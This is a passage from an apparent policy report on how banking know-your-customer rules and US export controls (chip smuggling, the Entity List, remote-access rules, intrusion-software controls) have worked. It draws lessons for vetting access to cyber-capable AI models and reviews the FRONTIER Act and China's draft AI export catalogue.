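There is somewhat more evidence on whether investigators use banks' reports. US firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018 and found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. The 4% figure probably understates use, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government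 for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, about 72% said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These include routine reports of large cash payments as well as suspicious activity reports. Both surveys could be accurate if most investigators find the database helpful but law enforcement never contacts banks about most individual reports.

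Reports can also be useful in bulk. According to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN published an analysis in September 2026 of investment scams run from overseas, based on 33,904 reports covering about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. A single bank would have seen only some odd transfers by a few of its customers. However, reporting suspected fraud does not mean the money is recovered.

### Penalties, over-reporting and lost accounts

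American authorities have imposed large penalties on firms that neglected these duties. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act and conspiring to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The bank had a monitoring system but did not use it for more than 90% of its transactions by value between 2018 and early 2024. One group of launderers moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave employees gift cards.

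Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. For several years it had let many customers trade after giving little more than an email address, and it had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, the largest penalty it has imposed on a broker. The company had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier case.

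In the TD Bank and Binance cases, the firms had not carried out the required checks, and a determined regulator could prove this from their own records. A firm that completed all the paperwork and still served a criminal is much harder to punish. The threat of penalties therefore gives banks a strong reason to have procedures but less reason to make sure they work.

The threat of fines also encourages banks to report too much. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that a payment is criminal. Filing a report takes the bank a few hours and gives it legal protection. Not filing could lead to a fine years later, when an examiner already knows that the payment was criminal. The bank will often file, which is usually called defensive reporting. If every bank does this, investigators have to find the serious reports among many defensive ones. The extent of defensive reporting is uncertain,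 because a bank has no reason to admit that it thought a report was pointless.

Banks can avoid the problem by refusing or dropping customers who look risky, a practice called "de-risking". A money-transfer company that serves Somali families may bring in modest fees, while checking its customers is expensive and a mistake could be ruinous. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer companies in Britain. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking found that the customers most affected were small money-transfer firms, charities that work in dangerous places and some foreign banks. It also found that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions, so the rules may matter mainly because they make small customers more expensive to serve.

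The experiment with 12 shell companies had a similar result. According to ICIJ, banks tended to accept or reject companies that seemed to carry a high risk of secrecy or terrorist financing, when they should have checked them more closely. Some rejected criminals could presumably try again through a company in New Zealand, while a lawful business in Pakistan can't so easily change where it comes from.

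### Changes to the US rules in 2025 and 2026

The United States briefly planned to collect the names of company owners itself, through the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. FinCEN exempted American companies by an interim rule in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, only some foreign companies that register to do business in the US still have to report, and only about owners who are not Americans. Marlow is a Delaware company, so it does not have to report its owners to FinCEN.

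This leaves banks as the main place where American companies have to state who owns them, and FinCEN has reduced the banks' work too. Since February 2026, a bank no longer has to ask about owners every time an existing customer opens another account. It still has to ask when the customer opens a first account, when it learns something that casts doubt on the earlier answer, and when its own risk procedures require it. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make this change permanent, with comments due by 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the proposal because repeating the same questions annoys customers and has little value. That seems right for honest companies, but a bank may now miss a change of ownership that a new form would have revealed.

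The November proposal also addresses immigration. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner, and the rule would confirm that they may ask about immigration status where other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale advises banks to be careful, because Congress, the states or a later administration may examine why they asked. A government that requires businesses to collect facts about their customers can also change which facts they collect and why.

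A proposal from April 2026 would change how regulators judge a bank's whole program. FinCEN (2026) wants examiners to distinguish a badly designed program from a sound one that staff operate badly. Under the proposal, a bank could have an effective program without detecting every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). Regulators would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. If they keep to this, banks should have less reason to file defensive reports. Examiners would also need a way to tell whether a program works, and the shell-company results suggest that reading its documents is a poor way to find out.

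Even where governments keep public registers of company owners, the entries can be unreliable. For years, Britain accepted entries to its register without checking them. Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr XXXXXX and for a Mr Jesus Christ, listed as living in "Heaven". Britain began requiring identity verification in November 2025.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that asks a company who its owners are will have the same trouble with stand-ins that Marlow's bank had with Stern's cousin, and it has fewer sources to check the answer against. Even the American register of company owners would not have helped, because only authorities and financial institutions were going to have access to it.

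The greatest difference between banking and AI is in how many companies hold a record of what a customer does. When Marlow sends $900,000 abroad, its own bank, the senders' banks and the receiving bank all have records. Any of them may notice something suspicious, and FinCEN can combine their reports. A prompt normally leaves a record only with the developer or a reseller, and no transaction connects a hacker's accounts at two companies. Even if both companies reported the hacker, an agency might not realise that the reports concerned the same customer unless a name, a payment card or a server appeared in both.

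Late action is also less effective against AI-assisted hacking than against financial crime. A court can sometimes freeze money months after it has left an account, but an AI developer cannot take back a working exploit once hackers have it. A report filed 30 days later could still help to warn victims or identify the group. Banking rules tolerate fairly weak checks on new customers partly because so much can be done afterwards. AI developers can do less afterwards, so they have less room to rely on weak initial checks.

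A developer has one advantage over a bank in that it can read the request itself, including the code and perhaps the target's address. Marlow's bank saw amounts, dates and names for transactions such as a $900,000 wire transfer, and had to guess at the business behind them. Even without proof of the target's consent, a developer has much more information than the bank had.

Criminals who want to spend money in the ordinary economy usually have to use a bank or a similar institution. Hackers refused by an AI developer can turn to open-weight models, so the refusal may hinder them less than a bank's refusal hinders a money launderer, unless the developer's model is much better than the open-weight ones.

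The experiments are probably the most useful method for an AI regulator to borrow. Researchers could apply to developers for cyber access using false employers, borrowed identities and companies like Marlow, vary the warning signs at random, and count how often each developer grants access. *Global Shell Games* needed little more than email accounts and time, and it revealed what years of official inspections had missed.

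## What customer checks have achieved in export control

Export control resembles the AI problem more closely than banking does, because governments use it to keep useful technology away from foreign militaries and intelligence services. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for dual-use goods, software and technical knowledge. An exporter must consider who will end up with the item (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use). The exporter therefore has to judge what a buyer intends, whereas a bank can at least look at past payments.

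### What a US exporter has to do

Suppose a server maker in Texas receives an order for 300 AI servers from a new data-centre company in Manila. The server maker first classifies the servers by finding their entry on the Commerce Control List. The entry and the destination determine whether the sale needs a licence. Servers with advanced AI chips need one for China but generally not for the Philippines. Even goods that are not on the list can need a licence because of the buyer or the intended use, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

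The exporter then checks the names of everyone involved against the government's Consolidated Screening List. This takes minutes and catches only parties that use a listed name.

The exporter then asks about the end user and end use. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's know-your-customer guidance, lets the exporter rely on the customer's answers, with no general duty to "go behind" them. But if the exporter notices a warning sign, which the Bureau calls a red flag, it must look into it. The guidance lists 29 red flags, one of them currently suspended. In one, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. In others, the customer has little business background, turns down routine installation or gives a freight company as the final destination. If the Manila company had no electricity supply for 300 servers, the exporter would have to ask why.

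If the customer has a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the exporter should drop the sale, or send the Bureau everything it knows and wait. An exporter that ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation, which under US export rules includes being aware that a violation is highly probable.

Exporters can't escape liability by avoiding information about how a customer will use a product. The guidance calls this "self-blinding" and gives the example of telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing the end use. A similar standard for AI developers would raise hard questions about whether they could agree not to keep some customers' requests.

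The Bureau also warns individual companies, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe two ways it does so. In a red flag letter, it tells a company that one of its customers may have illegally passed on the type of item the company sells. In a "Project Guardian" request, it asks companies and universities to watch for a particular buyer or product, hold any matching order and call the local enforcement office. Similar letters could give AI developers some of the intelligence that only the government holds.

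### The Entity List and the owners behind a name

Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign companies, universities and people on the Entity List, and the Bureau often reviews applications with a presumption of refusal. A committee from several departments adds a party by majority vote if specific facts suggest that the party acts, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy. In November 2021, for example, the Commerce Department listed the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru.

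A listed company can sometimes evade export controls by re-forming under a new name. The US Commerce Department listed the Chinese server maker Sugon in 2019. According to Tom's Hardware, some of Sugon's former executives then formed a new company, Nettrix, which acquired Nvidia chips. The department did not list Nettrix until March 2025.

A simpler way around the list is to buy through a subsidiary, because a listing does not automatically cover the companies that a listed firm owns. In September 2025 the Bureau issued its "affiliates rule" to close this gap. The rule extends the licence requirement to any foreign company in which listed parties hold a combined stake of 50% or more. In an example from Kharon, a company that sells screening services, one listed firm owns 35% of a company and another owns 15%, so the company is subject to the same licence requirements as its two owners. If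 that company owns half of a second company, the rule covers the second company too.

FinCEN's method for banks, which multiplies stakes along the chain, would attribute only 25% of the last company to the two listed firms. Under the affiliates rule, the calculation starts again at each level, so adding another layer of companies does not dilute a listed owner's share.

The affiliates rule would also have made it harder for exporters to claim uncertainty about a customer's ownership. An exporter that knew a customer had a listed owner would have had to establish the percentage and, if it could not, apply for a licence where the owner's listing required one. But the rule covers only ownership, so it would not apply to a company that a listed firm controlled with 49% of the shares, although the exporter should treat the connection as a red flag. Nor would it have covered Nettrix, unless Sugon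 or other listed parties owned at least half of it. The guidance's red flag for new customers that share senior managers with a listed company would fit Nettrix better.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks. The US suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. While the rule is suspended, selling to a subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent is probably still illegal, but the exporter has to recognise that the subsidiary is a front.

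The Bureau expected the one-year suspension to reduce licence applications by about 245, Thomson Reuters reports. That number is small, but it excludes sales that exporters would have refused without applying for a licence. The bargain with China is also a warning for AI policy, because a government that requires customer checks for security may trade them away for something else.

### Letters to one company, and exports inside the country

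The Bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company, without public comment, by writing to inform it that certain sales carry an unacceptable risk. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one about its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, several weeks before the Bureau published general rules. Another letter, in April 2025, covered the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

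These letters are fast, which would suit a newly discovered cyber ability in an AI model. But they bind only the recipient, so a competitor can keep selling a similar product until it gets its own letter.

An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Because of this rule, which exempts permanent residents of the United States, companies have to check the nationality of their own staff as well as their customers. The same problem arose again in June 2026, when the government barred foreign nationals from two AI models.

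### The dispute over intrusion software

Governments have already tried to control hacking tools through export licences. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items and control them through their own laws. In December 2013, its 41 members added tools for "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's protections to extract data or take control. Reports that repressive governments had used European spyware against dissidents had created pressure for such a control.

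The drafters knew that security researchers constantly exchange malware samples, so they controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. However, "technology" in export law includes technical explanations. A researcher who found a flaw in a German company's product and sent the company a working exploit could have been exporting the technology for developing intrusion software.

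The draft US rule of May 2015 would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions, and the Bureau planned to refuse licences by default for products that included zero-day exploits. Under the deemed-export rule, an American company might also have needed a licence to discuss a flaw with a foreign employee. Google said it could need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences to cover bug reports, emails and conversations. Researchers objected that attackers would keep using a flaw while defenders waited for permission to discuss it.

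The Bureau received hundreds of comments and never put the draft into force. The United States reopened talks with the other Wassenaar countries, and in December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the control on software to tools for creating, delivering or commanding intrusion software, because the earlier wording could have covered many ordinary testing products.

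The Bureau published a US rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. Its Authorized Cybersecurity Exports exception lets companies send most of these items to most countries without a licence. The exception is much narrower for countries such as China and Russia. It excludes nearly all sales to their governments, and it covers sales to private buyers there mainly when the purpose is to disclose flaws or respond to incidents, or when the sale serves one of a few favoured groups, such as banks and hospitals. The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's authorisation.

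The drafters thus made the controls depend mainly on the recipient and the purpose rather than the item, much as AI developers do in their rules for approved security users. The US took eight years to get from the Wassenaar agreement to a workable rule. AI abilities change much faster, so a regulator that started with a rule like the 2015 draft could harm defenders for several generations of models before correcting it.

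The exceptions clearly helped researchers, but it is much less clear that the final rule has kept intrusion tools from capable governments, which can develop their own or buy them elsewhere.

### Spyware companies that moved

Some countries never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, and others enforced its controls loosely. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes how spyware companies exploited these gaps. It draws on the think tank's Mythical Beasts project, which maps the global spyware market from 1992 to 2024. The project's first dataset, published in 2024, covered 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries, including 49 spyware vendors and 36 subsidiaries.

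The project found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid restrictions in any one country, a practice it calls jurisdiction hopping. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers when export controls restricted its sales. Founders and staff also reappeared at new companies after their old ones attracted attention, like the executives who left Sugon for Nettrix. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that regulators track individuals as well as companies, and extend ownership checks to resellers and investors.

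The dataset records corporate structures but not failed sales, so it can't show how many customers the controls kept away. A company may also open a foreign subsidiary for tax reasons or to be near its customers. Moving did not always keep a vendor in business. QuaDream reportedly shut down in 2023, shortly after Microsoft and the research group Citizen Lab published details of its spyware. Public exposure may have hurt the company more than licensing did.

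### How many chips got through

The largest recent test of export checks concerns Nvidia's AI chips. The US has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers nevertheless moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the AI computing power there.

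Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled. For the first, it added up public allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, and adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell. The results were similar, at about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thinks authorities and journalists may have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling.

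Trade statistics point in the same direction. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way.

Several cases involved red flags that the Bureau's guidance describes almost exactly. In Florida, four people used a sham company called Janford Realtor to send 400 Nvidia chips to China. An estate agency buying AI chips is similar to the guidance's example of a bakery ordering lasers. In the largest case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and others over servers worth $2.5 billion, which reportedly went to a little-known Bangkok company. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's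 going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had a few hundred.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how a large customer can pass a seller's review. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Nvidia's lawyer has said Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed raised no red flags, although Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review*, 2026). The Bureau's list of red flags includes customers with little business background and orders whose ultimate owner is uncertain.

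Whether Megaspeed also smuggled chips is disputed. In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the company's chips, but after visiting more warehouses it said it had identified substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies any smuggling. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the company imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Others in the supply chain evidently kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped.

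Inspections after a sale are supposed to catch what paperwork misses. US officials visit foreign buyers to check that items are where the exporter said they would be. In a typical recent year, they have made somewhat more than a thousand visits across all controlled products, which leaves few for AI chips. Sellers also inspect buyers' sites. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers diverted. Because chips can be moved the week after an inspector leaves, the research group C4ADS (2026) argues that companies should treat compliance as a continuing obligation.

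Penalties have grown, and TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* puts the Bureau's penalties and forfeitures over technology smuggling at nearly $420 million in a year. Most of this came from two companies. Applied Materials had to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, and Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $95 million. Both are established American companies with records that investigators can demand, while a shell company in Southeast Asia has much less to lose.

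### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until recently, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. The Bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Bureau took the same view of software that foreigners used on an American server but could not download. On that reasoning, a foreign hacker who sends requests to an AI model hosted in Virginia has not received an export, so a government may need another legal authority to regulate the transaction.

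The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, closes part of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers in these countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

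The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. This equals about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up linked data centres, so they can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's chips across several buildings. The duty also continues after the sale. A data centre in Manila that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

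This is the closest thing in current US law to the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud providers, though it depends on the customer's nationality, regardless of what the customer is building. It is too new to have results. It may slow Chinese companies that train large models, but it will do little to stop hackers who run an existing open-weight model, because they need far fewer than 760 chips.

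The Bureau used the same rule to remove an export classification that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 for the trained parameters of some AI models. Nobody had enforced the classification. US export checks on the chips, however, are stricter than they were a year ago.

### Where checks raised costs and where goods took another route

Prices are the best evidence that chip controls have had some effect. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. One dealer reportedly sold about $50 million worth of chips for more than $103 million. Buyers also lose the maker's support and have to rely on brokers who may cheat them. These are serious drawbacks for a company that wants 50,000 chips, and moving that many makes discovery more likely. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributes some of the pressure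 on Chinese developers to the November rule, which suggests that access to rented chips mattered a great deal to them.

The checks have done much less to stop small purchases. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months, often as part of larger contracts with obscure suppliers. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that the US had already blacklisted some of these universities. Cheap and common components are even harder to control. Fortune (2026) reports that ordinary American chips turn up in the Russian cruise missiles that hit Ukraine.

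In other cases, companies mainly found ways around the controls. Spyware vendors opened offices in countries with looser rules, and Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia that they could not import. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the limits on physical chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. China would probably have more computing power without the controls, but no one can say how much more, because the controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to expand.

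State hackers who want to use an AI model resemble the university more than the company that needs 50,000 chips, because they may need only a few accounts and can afford to pay double for them. A system that lets 1% of buyers through can still hold back a large training project, but a hacking group may need only one successful application. Export checks that work tolerably well for chips could therefore fail for model access unless the developer keeps monitoring customers after approving them. A developer can do this more easily than a chip exporter, which has to send someone to Malaysia to check whether a server is still there.

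## Deciding which developers and models to cover

A regulator that wants to vet developers first needs a test to separate the few models of concern from many thousands of harmless ones. Most proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, and usually set the threshold at 10²⁶. An Nvidia H100 chip running at a realistic 40% of its top speed would need about 70 million hours to perform that many operations, so a developer with 10,000 of them would need more than nine months.

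Training on that scale is hard to hide from whoever owns the chips, and a regulator can learn of it before the model exists. How well the model will be able to hack is much harder to predict.

### Checks by cloud providers on developers

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme for cloud providers used a compute threshold. They suggested initially setting it at the level used to train GPT-4, which was then one of the most capable models and had an estimated training cost of $50 million. Only a few models would have reached the threshold, and their developers could afford the paperwork.

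If a start-up booked enough chips to cross the threshold, the cloud provider would ask for proof of incorporation, a tax number, the names of directors and board members, and identity details for key staff and beneficial owners. It would check the answers against government registers, and ask what the computing was for and whether the start-up was subletting any of it. The provider would keep records of the customers it accepted and refused, which investigators could use later.

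The provider would then monitor how the customer used the chips. For example, a customer that had promised to run a finished model might be training a new one. The high-risk profile that triggers a report to the government might include a place on the Entity List, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more computing than leading models need. It might also include directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, but that criterion would flag many honest academics.

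The government could act on a report during training by having the provider suspend service. Egan and Heim also suggest changing the export rules so that companies on the Entity List would need a licence to rent computing above the threshold.

Developers could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a project among several cloud companies. Bank customers have done something similar. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by making smaller deposits, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. Cloud companies could catch a divided project by sharing information, although antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider. Egan and Heim raise the possibility that such companies should keep the same records about themselves, which relies heavily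 on their honesty.

Providers would look at how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected, but would not inspect code or data, to protect customers' privacy. This information is probably enough to tell that a customer is training a large model, but a hacking model and a translation model could look the same.

The banking precedent suggests that providers would need a regulator willing to fine them. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

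Egan and Heim concede that the scheme would miss some dangerous models. Even in 2023, some less advanced models that needed little computing power could help with targeted cyber attacks. A threshold low enough to include them would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful, so the government would have to find those models by other means, such as intelligence work.

### The US draft rule of January 2024

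The US government had started working on customer checks for cloud companies before Egan and Heim wrote, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for rules that would also make them report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. The department included both requirements in a draft rule in January 2024.

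Under the draft, each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. The provider would have collected each customer's name, address, contact details, payment source and IP addresses, and determined whether the customer or any beneficial owner was foreign. American providers would also have had to ensure that foreign resellers of their services ran similar programs. These requirements had no compute threshold, so they would have applied even to a customer who rented one small server.

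The AI reports covered large models that could aid or automate malicious cyber activity, such as finding vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up passwords or controlling an attack remotely. A provider can't tell from a customer's bill whether a model can do any of this. The department planned to publish technical conditions for identifying the models, and the 2023 order had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a large cluster of linked machines. Providers would therefore mostly have applied a compute test, even though the legal definition was based on a model's usefulness for hacking.

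The department could have exempted providers from the identification rules if they had a good program to deter abuse by looking for warning signs in customers' behaviour. This was a sensible option, because a hacker can give a false name more easily than hide what a rented server is doing. The exemption would also have favoured large companies that already had such programs.

The draft also described "special measures", which would have let the Commerce Department bar or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for all customers in a foreign jurisdiction, if that person or jurisdiction was a significant source of malicious activity on American cloud services. The department would first have had to investigate and find reasonable grounds. An investigation takes longer than sending an "is informed" letter to one chip company, but it would have given the department a factual basis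 for a measure that could cut off a country's honest customers.

CSET's comment that a duty on American providers alone would push customers to foreign ones applied to both the identification rules and the AI reports. Cloud companies and their trade groups also worried about losing foreign business, and objected to the cost of the checks and the vague description of the AI models. The complaint about vagueness seems right. Nearly any capable language model could help someone write a phishing email, so the definition depended almost entirely on technical conditions that the department had yet to write.

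President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which removed the main basis for the AI reports. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, but the Commerce Department did not turn the draft into a final rule. The November 2026 rule on rented chips revives part of the idea for large customers from a few countries.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would have developers register directly with the government if Congress passed it. The text of 22 July 2026 is the version prepared for introduction, and its bill number and committee are still blank.

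The bill sorts developers into three groups. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register and name owners; publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
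| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Pay for assessments by a licensed outside body at least every six months |

The registration duty resembles New York's, but large developers would file their disclosure statements with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A privately held company would have to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. Developers would renew the statement every year, and sooner if ownership of a model or other important details changed. The penalty for operating without a statement would be $10,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company that has spent $1 billion.

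The 5% threshold is much stricter than the 25% that banks use, and the five-year history would reveal an investor who sold shortly before the filing. But the bill requires publicly traded developers to disclose only owners of 50% or more, so a foreign government's fund could hold 40% without being disclosed.

The revenue test also leaves a gap, because a developer counts as large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory funded by a foreign government could spend $2 billion on models and not have to register if it sold almost nothing. This is odd for a law concerned partly with national security. Congress could fix it by counting a developer as large if it passes either threshold.

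The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Two of the listed kinds involve hacking. In one, the model gives help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available, and in the other, it carries out a cyber attack with no meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form and lawful activity by the federal government.

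Most known state-linked hacking would fall outside this definition. In the 2025 operation that used Claude Code, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so the attack arguably had meaningful oversight. The Russian group that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 stole emails and drone software, but nobody has shown that any single intrusion caused $1 billion in damage. Espionage usually harms a country gradually, and victims often still have copies of what the spies took.

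The definition also affects what developers report. They would have to report "critical safety incidents", which include theft of a model's weights, a developer losing control of a model, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The report would be due within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. A developer would not have to report a customer just because it found that the customer was an intelligence service.

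The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, or restrict it for particular people or categories of people. This broad power would apply to smaller frontier developers as well as large ones.

The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that could move both ways, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model three years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold. Barring reductions protects small companies from regulation that gradually expands, but it also means that coverage of dangerous models could only shrink unless Congress changed the law.

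### China's draft export catalogue

China has proposed controls on which AI technologies its companies may export. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. The proposal came as China and the United States were making progress on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (PBS News, 2026).

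Two of China's proposed AI entries directly concern hacking. One would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates or alters malicious code, and the other would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the ministry says it is concerned people could use these technologies to attack critical infrastructure or get around national security defenses.

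The draft has numerical thresholds for large models. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese news magazine, a model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

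Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, have their own thresholds. One covers agents that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing the work and 90% success on the subtasks. Another covers systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once. These thresholds reflect the abilities a hacking operation needs more closely than a parameter count does, but a travel-booking system could also meet them.

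Unlike a fixed compute threshold, the ranking condition adjusts as the technology improves. But it is flawed as a safety test, because a model would drop out of the top ten once enough better ones appeared, even though it was no less dangerous. Companies would also need to know whose ranking counted.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the parameter threshold, but ranks among the top ten. The controls still would not apply to it because its developer has published the weights, and the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so it does not qualify for this exemption. Unless the final catalogue treats publication itself as an export, a company could avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights, which would make them available to anyone, including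 foreign intelligence services.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft applies when a company deploys a restricted model overseas but excludes access through an API. A hacker in another country could therefore send requests to a restricted Chinese model without this counting as an export. The American reasoning on remote software leads to a similar result.

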